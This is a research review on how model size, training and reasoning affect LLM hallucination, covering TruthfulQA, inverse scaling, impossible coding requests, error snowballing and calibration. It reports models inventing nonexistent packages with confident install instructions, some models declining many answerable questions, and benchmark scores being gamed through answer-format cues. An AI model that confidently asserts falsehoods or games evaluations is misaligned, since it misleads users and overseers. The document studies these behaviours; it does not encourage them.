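According to Jackson and colleagues' summary, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang, 2025) argues that most benchmarks reward a guess over an admission of ignorance, which reinforces overconfidence during post-training. A developer who wants a high leaderboard rank will favour a model that always answers, much as students answer every question in an exam that doesn't deduct marks for errors.

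The rule behind this is simple. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $k$ points. A model that has a probability $q$ of being right can expect to earn

$$q - k(1-q)$$

by answering. This is better than declining only if

$$q > \frac{k}{1+k}.$$

| Penalty for a wrong answer ($k$) | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 (accuracy alone) | 0% |
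| 0.5 | 33% |
| 1 (AA-Omniscience net score) | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

If a model guesses on 1,000 questions with a 1% chance of being right on each, it will give the user about 10 correct answers and 990 false ones. Graded on accuracy alone, it earns about 10 points and ranks above an equally knowledgeable model that declines to answer. The net score, before scaling, also subtracts a point for each wrong answer, so the guessing model earns about 10 points and loses about 990.

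The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on how much harm the answer does. With a penalty of 1, a model that declined every question would have scored 0 and come fourth of the 36 models in the November 2025 results. Jackson and colleagues consider lowering the penalty to 0.5, so that a model with half its answers right and half wrong would score 25 instead of 0. The lower penalty would also make it worthwhile to answer with a one-in-three chance of being right, which is more suitable for a casual quiz than for a question about a drug dose.

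Under this rule, a model can have a high hallucination rate without showing bad judgement. Suppose it has a 60% chance of being right on each of 100 questions. To maximise its expected net score, it should answer all of them, getting about 60 right and 40 wrong. Its net score would be about 20, and its hallucination rate would be 100% because it never declined. If it declined every question, both figures would be zero. Some of Fable 5.1's 22 wrong answers may be reasonable bets like these. Checking this would require knowing how likely each answer was to be right and whether the model's confidence matched that probability, which is called calibration.

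If only accuracy counts, the best policy for a model of any size is to answer every question, so incentives alone do not predict a difference between large and small models. Size may matter more once training rewards caution. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested a reward for saying "I don't know" during reinforcement learning, which raises the confidence a model needs before answering is worthwhile. A moderate reward significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models. One possible reason is that small models are unsure of so much that requiring more confidence also suppresses many of their right answers.

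### Programming requests that cannot be met

A question with no correct answer is a cleaner test of whether a model can decline, because the model cannot get it right by luck. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) wrote 270 programming requests that cannot be met. Some are impossible in theory, such as exactly counting the distinct items in an endless stream with a fixed amount of memory. Others name a software package or feature that sounds real but does not exist. Dasu and colleagues tested 17 open models of 6.7 to 671 billion parameters on these requests and on 91 similar ones that could be met.

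A response counted as a hallucination if the model wrote code that relied on something nonexistent or impossible, even if it added a warning. The rates below are shares of all requests in each category, not of failures.

| Total parameters | Models | All 270 requests | Impossible in theory | Plausible but nonexistent | Nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion or less | 4 | 77% | 84% | 88% | 100% |
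| 14–32 billion | 8 | 51% | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion or more | 5 | 40% | 32% | 61% | 85% |

Larger models hallucinated less about theoretical impossibilities, with a rank correlation between size and hallucination of −0.71 (p = 0.002). For things that could exist but did not, the correlation was weaker, at −0.47, and fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model tested, accepted all 22 invented JavaScript and Rust packages as real. When asked to use one called dotenv-vault-lite, it gave an installation command, a list of options and a security tip. Sixteen of the 17 models accepted that package.

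A model can reject many impossible programs by applying a few general principles, but whether a particular package exists is an isolated fact that no principle settles. The model would have to notice that it has no memory of the package, and it would remember many real but obscure packages just as poorly. Models were much better at catching names that looked wrong. They accepted a misspelled version of a real package name 14% of the time, compared with 94% for invented JavaScript packages. Li saw a similar pattern with facts. Models gave wrong answers to 37–47% of questions about founding years, for which any four-digit number looks plausible, and to under 1% of questions about capitals, though the capitals were also better known.

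The trend with size is less certain than it looks in the table, because the models also differ in age and numerical precision. The four smallest models date from 2023 or 2024 and the five largest from 2025 or 2026, so better training methods may account for part of the improvement. Dasu and colleagues also ran every model of up to 32 billion parameters with its weights rounded to 4 bits, and the larger ones at full precision.

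Comparisons within a family remove some of these problems, and they show that size can help a good deal but does not always do so. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, with 21 and 117 billion parameters, both hallucinated on 46% of requests. The larger one did slightly better on theoretical impossibilities (26% against 30%) and no better on nonexistent things (80% against 79%). Dasu and colleagues call this their cleanest comparison, but the two models are closer in size than their totals suggest, since they use 3.6 and 5.1 billion active parameters. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder models, which are dense, come from the same year and both ran at 4 bits, the hallucination rate fell from 69% at 7 billion parameters to 37% at 32 billion.

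The models hardly ever refused a request that could be met (1 case in 1,547), so their low refusal rates were not a trade-off for avoiding needless refusals. Two thirds of the hallucinations came with no warning. In another 19%, the model noted that the task might be impossible or the package might not exist, but wrote the code anyway. Requests phrased as material for internal documentation produced hallucinations 64% of the time, compared with 43–44% when a learner or a casual questioner seemed to be asking. Overall, the choice of request explained 34% of the variation in outcomes, and the choice of model explained 15%.

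MiniMax-M3, with 428 billion parameters, was the only large model that resisted invented names fairly well. It accepted 31% of all nonexistent things and half of the invented JavaScript and Rust packages. On 28 of 361 prompts, including eight requests that could be met, it reasoned until it used up its allowance of 16,384 tokens and gave no answer.

Invented package names are also a security risk, since an attacker can register a name that models tend to make up and wait for developers to install it. Checking names against the official registry would catch many of these cases at any model size, but not the 43% of hallucinations in which the code could run and only the comments or explanation contained a false claim.

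### Training compared with size

The largest differences in guessing are between developers and between model generations. On the three hardest tiers of his benchmark, Li divided each model's wrong answers by the sum of its wrong answers and refusals, which is the hallucination rate with partial answers left out.

| Models | Hallucination rate on obscure questions |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini | 98–99% |
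| OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and nano | 3–4% |
| Google's smaller Gemma models | 89–97% |
| Google's larger Gemma and Gemini models | 10–90% |
| Anthropic's Claude models | 3–28% (average 11%) |

GPT-4.1-mini, the smaller version of GPT-4.1, has practically the same rate as the larger model. The rate fell by about 95 percentage points from GPT-4.1-mini to GPT-5 mini. Both are small models in their generation, so the most likely cause is a change in how OpenAI trained them to handle uncertainty. The differences between model sizes in the evidence on guessing are all much smaller.

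Larger models guess wrongly less often than smaller ones in some comparisons and more often in others. In Li's data, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro guessed wrongly less often than the smaller Gemini 3 Flash (10% against 35%). But on AA-Omniscience in 2025, Anthropic's Haiku guessed wrongly less often than the larger Sonnet and Opus (26% against 48% for each).

A more cautious model can also give fewer correct answers. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15% of the questions in Li's fifth tier, and its successor, Sonnet 4, refused 85%. Sonnet 4 gave fewer false answers, but overall accuracy also fell, from 72.6% to 51.1%. Li thinks Sonnet 4 probably still had most of the missing facts and declined to state them, but the test cannot prove this. Sonnet 4 also declined 49% of the requests in Robertson and colleagues' benchmark, so its reluctance to answer was not limited to Li's questions.

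A model that is cautious in one kind of task may not be cautious in another. When Robertson and colleagues asked OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B for encyclopedia-style overviews, it declined 56% of the requests, among the highest rates they recorded. But when Dasu and colleagues asked the same model to write code using packages and features that did not exist, it complied with 79% of the requests.

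## Popular falsehoods that larger models learn to repeat

A language model can give a false answer because its training text makes that answer likely. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, call this an imitative falsehood. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. The smallest, with 350 million, replied only that you smash a mirror. GPT-3 also gave the product of 1,241 and 123 as 14,812 instead of 152,643, but it made that error because it had not learned multiplication well enough, not because a popular belief made the number likely.

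Better prediction should reduce errors in multiplication but could increase imitative falsehoods. Suppose that 60% of the passages that answer the question "What happens if you break a mirror?" mention bad luck. A model that predicts text perfectly gives that answer a probability of 60%, and software that always picks the most likely answer will produce it every time. A weaker model assigns more probability to irrelevant continuations, so it may happen not to repeat the superstition.

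### The original TruthfulQA results

Lin and colleagues wrote 817 questions that some people would answer falsely because of a misconception. The questions cover 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. They counted an answer as true if it avoided any false statement, so "I have no comment" passed. They also judged whether each answer was informative, without knowing which model had written it. One person with internet access answered 250 of the questions and gave true answers to 94% of them.

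Truthfulness fell from 43.6% in GPT-Neo, an open model with 125 million parameters, to 26.8% in GPT-J, a related model with 6 billion. GPT-3 showed a similar fall. The last two columns of the table are derived from the published percentages.

| Model | True | Informative | True and informative | False and informative | True share of informative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 125M | 43.6% | 54.3% | 10.3% | 44.0% | 19% |
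| GPT-J 6B | 26.8% | 90.0% | 18.2% | 71.8% | 20% |
| GPT-3 350M | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% | 58.5% | 20% |
| GPT-3 175B | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% | 79.4% | 19% |
| GPT-3 175B, told to avoid myths | 58.1% | 63.3% | 21.4% | 41.9% | 34% |

The small models scored higher because they gave more answers that conveyed nothing. Their informative answers were true about as rarely as those of the large models. The drop in uninformative answers as models grew resembles the fall in avoidance that Zhou and colleagues later found. Users were still worse off with the larger models, which gave many more informative but false answers.

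Awkward wording could also have caused the errors. To check this, Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in their questions to turn them into ordinary trivia, such as by asking about a white cat instead of a black one, or chocolate chip cookies instead of fortune cookies. Truthfulness on these control questions rose with size in every model family. The researchers also paraphrased the original questions, and the largest GPT-3 and GPT-J models still did worse than smaller models in the same families, although these answers were graded by a fine-tuned model rather than by people. Both results make wording an unlikely explanation for most of the errors.

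### Questions selected against GPT-3

A more serious objection is that the way Lin and colleagues chose the questions lowered the score of the largest model in the study, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They discarded questions that it consistently answered correctly, which left 437 "filtered" questions. They then wrote another 380 without testing them on the model.

The filtered scores below are calculated from the published overall and unfiltered averages. All scores run from 0 to 1, with partial credit for partly true answers.

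| GPT-3 size | 437 filtered questions | 380 unfiltered questions |
|---|---|---|
| 350M | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| 1.3B | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| 6.7B | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| 175B | 0.14 | 0.28 |

The objection holds for the step from 6.7 to 175 billion parameters, where truthfulness fell only on the filtered questions and the small rise on the others could be chance. But selection does not explain the earlier decline, which appears in both sets. On the unfiltered questions, scores also fell from 0.38 in the smallest GPT-Neo model to 0.29 in GPT-J, and no questions had been filtered against either model. The unfiltered set is not fully independent, because the people who wrote it had already learned what kind of question GPT-3 got wrong. Even so, the evidence for a decline is good up to about 7 billion parameters and poor beyond that.

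### The Inverse Scaling Prize

Most of the winning tasks in McKenzie and colleagues' contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, did not involve myths. McKenzie and colleagues proposed four causes for the inverse trends. The last column shows Wei and colleagues' PaLM results for each cause.

| Proposed cause | Winning tasks | Example of the error | Trend with PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised text overrides the instruction | 4 | Ending "Absence makes the heart grow" with "fonder" when told to end it with "heavy" | 2 U-shaped, 2 inverse |
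| The model imitates errors in its training text | 1 | Rejecting a valid argument that people often reject | U-shaped |
| An easier task distracts from the real one | 4 | Answering "dog" when asked what a beagle is not | 2 U-shaped, 2 inverse |
| Correct examples in the prompt mislead | 2 | Judging a bet by its outcome instead of its odds | 1 U-shaped, 1 improving |

Only the second cause corresponds to imitative falsehoods, and the task behind it is weaker evidence than it appears. For example, the model reads that if John has a pet, he has a dog, and that John has no dog. It must then say whether it follows that John has no pet. The correct answer is "yes". Small models answered "yes" nearly every time, and larger ones almost never did. People often get this kind of inference wrong, so McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models learned the mistake from human writing. However, "yes"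 was the right answer to all 1,236 questions. A model that always said "yes" would score 100% without any reasoning, so the drop in accuracy does not show that small models reasoned better. GPT-4 later answered almost perfectly.

When Wei and colleagues put a single solved example in front of each question, the trends on the four tasks that still got worse with PaLM became U-shaped or flat. But GPT-4 still scored below chance, and below every GPT-3 model, on the task of ending famous quotes differently. Models trained on human feedback also showed a stronger inverse trend than base models when asked to copy a sentence that contained a mistake.

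Recent models still show a related inverse trend. *When Context Misleads* (2026) reports that larger base models in Alibaba's Qwen3 family are better at learning from examples in the prompt but worse at resisting examples that follow a misleading rule. Of the leading models tested, only GPT-5.6 Sol answered according to reality more than half the time, at 55%. Because the falsehoods come from the prompt rather than the training text, these results are not evidence that larger models have learned more myths. They do suggest that getting better at picking up patterns can also make a model easier to mislead.

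### Gopher and the effect of post-training

DeepMind's *Scaling Language Models* (2021) reported the first clear exception to the TruthfulQA trend within months. It tested base models of the Gopher family on a multiple-choice version, with one true answer among several false ones. Accuracy rose with model size in all four setups.

| Setup | 1.4B | 7.1B | 280B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, options not shown | 22.5% | 25.3% | 27.3% |
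| DeepMind's prompt, options not shown | 20.4% | 21.5% | 25.3% |
| DeepMind's prompt, options shown | 21.7% | 23.0% | 29.5% |
| As above, with ten solved examples | 22.0% | 22.9% | 43.7% |

In the setup closest to the original, increasing the number of parameters 200-fold raised the score by only 5 percentage points. The jump to 43.7% is less informative, because the ten examples came from the benchmark and could have taught the model what kind of answer the test counted as correct. Leaked questions cannot explain any of these gains, because DeepMind assembled the training text about a year before the benchmark appeared.

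*Scaling Language Models* suggests that GPT-3 did badly because it was used to select the questions, which fits the difference between the filtered and unfiltered scores. It also suggests that Gopher's more representative training text helped. Lin and colleagues note that DeepMind had filtered this text more heavily to favour high-quality scientific sources. If reliable sources make up more of the training text, the most likely answer is more often the true one, so the effect of size depends on the text a model learns to imitate.

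Telling GPT-3 to avoid common myths, and to say "I have no comment" unless it was certain, raised its truthfulness from 20% to 58%. Most of the gain came from declining to answer, and the share of answers that were both true and informative rose by only 3 percentage points.

Post-training reversed the trend. Anthropic trained a family of models to answer as if a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless replies were always present. Among the largest of these models, scores on the multiple-choice test rose with size, while scores for the same models without this training fell, as GPT-3's had. This is the best evidence from the period that post-training, rather than some difference between developers, caused the reversal, although each curve is based on about three model sizes.

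OpenAI's *WebGPT* (2021) found a similar reversal in written answers. After the company fine-tuned GPT-3 models to search the web, larger models gave true and informative answers more often than smaller ones, which was not the case with the original models. The experiment combined search with fine-tuning, so it did not measure how much each contributed.

Progress still looked slow at the time. Lin and colleagues extrapolated the trend for InstructGPT, OpenAI's version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, and calculated that a model with $10^{20}$ parameters would score just 48%. Actual progress was faster, as they had warned it probably would be.

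### Scores in 2025 and 2026

In *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, posted in January 2025, the benchmark's creators report that the inverse trend no longer holds, even for recent base models. They judge that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet probably performs close to human level on a new version with two options per question. They are less certain about base models than about the strongest post-trained models, because they do not know exactly how base models scale on the new version or on written answers.

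Newer models still get some TruthfulQA questions wrong. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) gave multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA to ten models, mostly from 2025, and average accuracy was about 77%. Some of the wrong answers reflect faults in the questions. Accuracy was 93% on the few questions that had at most one of the writing errors the researchers looked for.

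A search found 47% of the benchmark's questions on the web, so models may have seen the answers in training. Average accuracy was 76% on those questions and 78% on the rest, which gives no sign that leaks raised the scores. But this comparison is weak evidence, because the search software missed many copies. Anyone has also been able to download the whole benchmark since 2021, so models may have seen the other questions too. A leak would tend to favour large models, which can memorise more. Recent scores therefore cannot show how much of any improvement with size comes from better judgement about myths.

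Models can also gain points from the way the answers are written. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the old multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The two-option version was meant to fix this, but Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, still got 68.9%, compared with 50% for guessing, from six features such as answer length and the number of negations. Negation was by far the most useful feature, which is partly legitimate because the right response to a question about a myth is often "no".

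It is less clear that current models rely on such cues. When Balepur and colleagues hid the questions, three leading models still answered 83% of them correctly by majority vote, but they had usually inferred the question. Only 6% of the questions still appeared to be answerable through shortcuts. Namjoo and colleagues removed the answer pairs with the strongest cues, leaving 476 of 790, and the ranking of 14 open models changed little (a rank correlation of 0.915). The cues therefore affect absolute scores more than comparisons between models, at least for the mostly small and older models in that check.

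### Base models and post-trained models

The mechanism behind the 2021 claim still holds for base models. Training a model to predict text rewards it for repeating a popular falsehood whenever that falsehood is the most likely continuation, and a larger model can learn the falsehood better. At the same level of general ability, base models still score well below post-trained ones on TruthfulQA, according to its creators. But the prediction that base models would keep getting worse as they grew has failed, probably because many sources debunk the benchmark's famous myths and larger models learn the debunking too. Larger models could still repeat a falsehood more often if few sources correct it, but TruthfulQA would be unlikely to include such a falsehood.

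The claim that larger models repeat more popular misconceptions no longer holds for post-trained models. The highest scores on TruthfulQA now tend to come from the most capable models. The test also rewards knowledge, so this does not mean that size makes a model more inclined to tell the truth. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found that scores on many safety benchmarks closely track general ability and training compute. TruthfulQA's creators accept that if post-training made all models equally inclined to tell the truth, most of the remaining differences in score would come from ability.

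The old result is still cited as if it were current. *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) cites TruthfulQA and the Inverse Scaling Prize among the evidence that larger models are more prone to deception. Neither measured deception, since a model can repeat a myth from its training text without aiming to mislead. Agreeing with a false belief because the user holds it is different from both, and post-training can encourage it.

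## Errors that build up in long answers and long reasoning

A language model continues from text that includes its own mistakes, and a likely continuation of a false claim is one that agrees with it. An early mistake can therefore lead to further errors in the same answer, including errors that, unlike popular myths, never appeared in the training text.

### How one error leads to the next

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 whether 9,677 is prime. It wrongly answered no and offered 13 × 745 as proof (the product is 9,685). In a new conversation, it correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9,677. They also asked GPT-4 and ChatGPT 1,500 yes/no questions about primes, US senators and flight connections. Both models nearly always answered yes or no before showing any working, and only 17% of GPT-4's answers and 40% of ChatGPT's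 were right. In separate conversations, GPT-4 correctly identified as false 87% of the false claims it had used to justify its wrong answers, and ChatGPT identified 67% of its own.

The low accuracy is partly due to the test's design. The correct answer was "yes" for every question about primes and "no" for all the others, so a model biased toward the opposite answer would fail almost all of them. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering cut error rates to 10% or less on primes and 30% or less on flights, and eliminated errors on senators.

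Recognising a false claim later does not prove that an earlier error caused it. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested directly whether earlier errors cause later ones. At every turn, a model had to look up a word's number in a dictionary it had been given and add that number to a running total. The researchers then rewrote the conversation to make a chosen share of the model's earlier answers wrong. The more errors they planted, the less often the model did the 100th addition correctly, even when that addition was judged separately from the earlier ones. Greater size helped models handle longer conversations, and those with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but planted errors still made them worse.

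Larger models still completed longer tasks because they made fewer errors in the first place. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, and errors are independent, it has an even chance of completing

$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

steps without a mistake. That is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. Past errors make real performance worse than this. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first step, but its chance of an error-free run fell below 50% within 15 turns. The difficulty of each step also matters. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), which used Qwen3 models of the same sizes, found that a written counter held up where the running total had failed, since the model only had to add one each time.

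When Sinha and colleagues let the Qwen3 models reason before each answer, planted errors no longer had any effect. This may be because the models' reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers.

### Running out of reliable facts

Long answers can also become less accurate without snowballing. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths. The share of correct claims fell from 94.5% in 100-word biographies to 90.5% in 500-word ones. To test whether early errors caused the drop, they changed a fact in the first sentence, such as a date of birth, and had the model continue. The later sentences were 91.2% correct after the false opening and 90.8% after the original one.

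They concluded that the model mostly ran out of facts it knew well. Its error rate was 2 to 3 percentage points higher when it had to write 400 words about one part of a person's life than when it could divide them between two parts. However, the planted errors were a weak test of snowballing, because little else in a biography depends on the person's birthday. The study also tested only one model, so it cannot show whether size matters.

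### Chakrabarti's comparison of model sizes

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) argues that false claims snowball faster in bigger models. The study covers 11 models from three families: six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, three Llama models with 1 to 8 billion, and two OLMo models with 7 and 32 billion. None reasoned at length before answering. The prompts came from three benchmarks. FActScore supplied 64 people for biographies, LongFact++ 401 general topics, and WildHallucinations 48 subjects that people had mentioned to chatbots.

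Anthropic's Claude split each answer into separate claims and checked them by searching the web or, for WildHallucinations, a set of saved web pages. Claims that it found no support for counted as false. No person checked Claude's verdicts. Chakrabarti then fitted a curve to estimate the share of false claims at the start of an answer, $p_0$, and at the end, $p_1$, and calculated the relative rise:

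$$\frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_0}$$

On LongFact++, this rise was 14% for the smallest Qwen3 model and 153% for the largest. The paper concludes that bigger models are less reliable, but converting the same results back into shares of false claims shows the opposite. The "end" and "points" columns below are derived from the published figures.

| Qwen3 model | False at start | Relative rise | False at end | Rise in points | Rise in log-odds |
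|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 63.0% | 14% | 72% | 9 | 0.40 |
| 1.7B | 38.3% | 49% | 57% | 19 | 0.75 |
| 4B | 26.5% | 87% | 49% | 23 | 1.00 |
| 8B | 21.2% | 97% | 42% | 20 | 0.98 |
| 14B | 18.7% | 82% | 34% | 15 | 0.81 |
| 32B | 11.1% | 153% | 28% | 17 | 1.14 |

The share of false claims more than doubles from the start to the end of the Qwen3 32B model's answers. Even so, the share at the end is smaller than for any smaller Qwen3 model, and less than half the share at the start of the 0.6B model's answers. Counted directly over whole answers, the share of false claims also falls with each increase in model size, from 63% at 0.6B to 25% at 32B.

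Dividing by the starting error rate exaggerates the decline of models that start with few errors. The paper's most striking figure is a 39-fold increase in degradation from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-32B on biographies. The smaller model starts with 90% of its claims false, so its error rate could rise by at most 11% in relative terms, even if every claim at the end were false. The larger model starts at 14%, so its rate could rise by more than 600%.

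Log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of false to true claims, do not have this built-in ceiling. On that measure, the decline becomes steeper as models grow from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, with no clear trend above that size. The decline may therefore be somewhat faster in larger models than in very small ones, but the difference is far smaller than 39-fold. The pattern also varies by model family. On biographies, the relative rise was smaller in the 32B OLMo model than in the 7B one, although the estimate for the larger model is very uncertain.

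The best evidence that errors build up in long answers comes from WildHallucinations. Qwen3-32B's share of false claims rose from 45% at the start of an answer to about 85% at the end. The 4B model's rose from 59% to 82%, so the larger model's advantage had disappeared by the end. However, the 14B model ended at about 70%, which makes a steady trend with size doubtful, and the test covered only 48 subjects. Claude also counted claims as false if the saved pages did not mention them, which could penalise true but obscure details. Such details are probably more common late in an answer.

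### Do errors cluster more in larger models?

Chakrabarti also measured how much more often a claim was false when the claim before it was false. This repeat-error ratio rose from 1.08 in Qwen3-0.6B to 1.71 in Qwen3-8B, the largest model in this part of the study. The calculation uses only answers that contain both true and false claims, to reduce the influence of hard topics.

| Qwen3 model | False after a true claim | False after a false claim | Ratio | Difference in points |
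|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 74% | 80% | 1.08 | 6 |
| 1.7B | 48% | 68% | 1.40 | 20 |
| 4B | 39% | 60% | 1.54 | 21 |
| 8B | 29% | 50% | 1.71 | 21 |

The ratio keeps rising with model size mainly because false claims after true ones become rarer. The difference between the two rates, in percentage points, hardly changes above 1.7 billion parameters, and after an error, the 8B model is still less likely than the 0.6B model to make another. When the models always picked the most likely token, the ratio did not rise steadily with size but peaked at 2.14 in the 4B model and was 1.79 at 14B. This check used only 32 prompts.

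Errors can cluster even when one does not cause the next, because neighbouring claims often concern the same part of a subject. For example, a model that knows little about someone's childhood may get several details of it wrong independently.

### Reducing disagreement with a larger model

To look for a cause, Chakrabarti compared each model's token probabilities with those of a larger model from the same family. The disagreement on a token is the difference between the logarithms of its two probabilities. The average disagreement, called the bias, measures how far apart the models are overall, and the spread measures how much the disagreement varies between tokens. Even when two models are close on average, the smaller one can assign a substantial probability to a token to which the larger one assigns a very low probability. If the software picks that token, the rest of the answer has to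 continue from it.

The average squared disagreement equals the squared bias plus the variance, which is the square of the spread. Both terms shrank as models grew, but the squared bias shrank faster, so the variance's share of the total rose from 31% at 1.7 billion parameters to 49% at 14 billion. After a false claim began, the spread stayed high for longer than the model's own uncertainty did, so detectors that rely on that uncertainty could miss later errors.

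In the main experiment, the larger model ran alongside the smaller one. When the larger model strongly favoured a token that the smaller model underrated, software adjusted the smaller model's probabilities for a few tokens, reducing the spread while keeping the bias the same. In six models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, this removed 35–74% of the false claims in the rest of the answer. In Qwen3-14B, the share of false claims fell from 22% to 9%. Increasing the spread instead brought no such benefit in the Qwen3 and OLMo models.

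This is good evidence that a larger model can steer a smaller one away from false claims, but weaker evidence about snowballing. The adjustment uses the larger model's probabilities to decide which tokens to suppress, so some of its knowledge may influence the answer even when the average disagreement stays fixed. Chakrabarti picked the best setting for each model after seeing the results, and four of the six models had only about 20 answers each. The paper describes the result as an upper limit rather than a practical method.

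A second experiment adjusted only the tokens between two consecutive false claims. The second claim was then true in 21–60% of cases. But Chakrabarti had selected these answers because both claims were false, so generating the second claim again without any adjustment would also have corrected some of them. In Qwen3-8B, only about half of the claims that follow a false one are also false.

### Whether longer reasoning reduces factual errors

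Reasoning before an answer gives a model a chance to correct an early mistake, but also more text in which to build on it. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested 14 models on factual questions, which they answered from memory with increasing amounts of reasoning. For most models, accuracy did not rise consistently. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at the highest setting as at the lowest, with almost no change in accuracy.

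Longer reasoning often led to more wrong answers. On SimpleQA, they increased by 9 per 100 questions for GPT-5, more than 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b, mainly because the models attempted more questions. For gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new wrong answers were to questions it had declined when reasoning briefly. Where longer reasoning reduced errors, it mostly did so by making the model decline. Declining accounted for 93% of the errors that Grok-3 mini avoided on SimpleQA.

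Zhao, Hooi and Ng also saw signs of confirmation bias in gpt-oss-20b, which invented details to support a tentative answer and grew more confident in it. Their claim that the final wrong answer appeared earlier at high reasoning effort is less convincing. It first appeared 17% of the way through the reasoning at high effort, compared with 46% at low effort. But the high-effort reasoning was more than eight times as long on average, so the answer probably appeared later when counted in tokens.

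Some reasoning is still usually better than none. The table compares each model on SimpleQA with reasoning off or at its minimum and with a modest amount of reasoning.

| Model | Right per 100, without → with | Wrong per 100, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20 → 41 | 25 → 15 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 → 22 | 82 → 41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13 → 22 | 29 → 48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23 → 26 | 38 → 46 |
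| Qwen3-14B | 4 → 3 | 49 → 33 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4 → 3 | 77 → 30 |

The two small Qwen3 models gave fewer wrong answers only because they declined more often. They may have stored too few of the facts for reasoning to retrieve. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested whether models lack facts or have stored them but can't recall them. It counted a fact as stored if a model could complete it when given the Wikipedia text leading up to it, and as known if the model could also answer differently worded questions about it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% without reasoning. Across 13 models, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that the models had stored but did not know without reasoning. Larger models had stored more facts but were not necessarily better at recalling them.

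Later work also found that the benefit levels off. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the phrase "Let me think" repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a corrected version of SimpleQA was 26.2% with this filler, compared with 20.6% without reasoning, so part of the benefit comes from extra computation alone. Lengthening the filler raised accuracy up to about 2,000 tokens and lowered it beyond that.

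Real reasoning helped more than filler because the model recalled related facts that led it to the answer, but recalling false facts did harm. On the same set of questions, 41% of final answers were right when every fact in the reasoning was correct, compared with 26% when at least one was false. Part of the gap arises because hard questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared different attempts at the same question. This is the clearest sign of errors building up within reasoning about facts, though it is still a correlation.

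The effect also depends on the task. In *HalluWorld* (2026), extended reasoning reduced Claude Opus 4.6's errors about things it could read directly in the prompt from 3.7% to 1.7%, but errors on questions that required working out what would happen next rose from 20.1% to 25.2%.

Zhao, Hooi and Ng give a mathematical reason why reasoning cannot replace missing knowledge. If nothing in a question hints at its answer $A$, the model's final response $R$ cannot contain more information about $A$ than the trained model $M$ already does:

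$$I(A;R) \le I(A;M)$$

Here $I$ is the amount of information one thing gives about another. A search tool lifts this limit. With one, more reasoning raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy on difficult research questions from 41% to 53% and cut wrong answers from 17 to 8 per 100. Without the tool, nearly 20 times as much reasoning left accuracy unchanged and added more than 10 wrong answers per 100.

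## Calibration and model size

When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 70% confidence, about 70% of them are correct. Good calibration makes it possible to decide when a model should answer or decline. Larger models look better calibrated than small ones in some studies and no better in others, mainly because researchers measure confidence in different ways.

### Expected calibration error

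The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts a model's answers into groups, or bins, by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its share of right answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, give the formula as

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

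where $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$ and $N$ the total number. Suppose a model gives 100 answers that fall into three bins.

| Answers in bin | Average confidence | Right | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95% | 40 (80%) | 15 points | 7.5 points |
| 30 | 70% | 18 (60%) | 10 points | 3 points |
| 20 | 40% | 10 (50%) | 10 points | 2 points |

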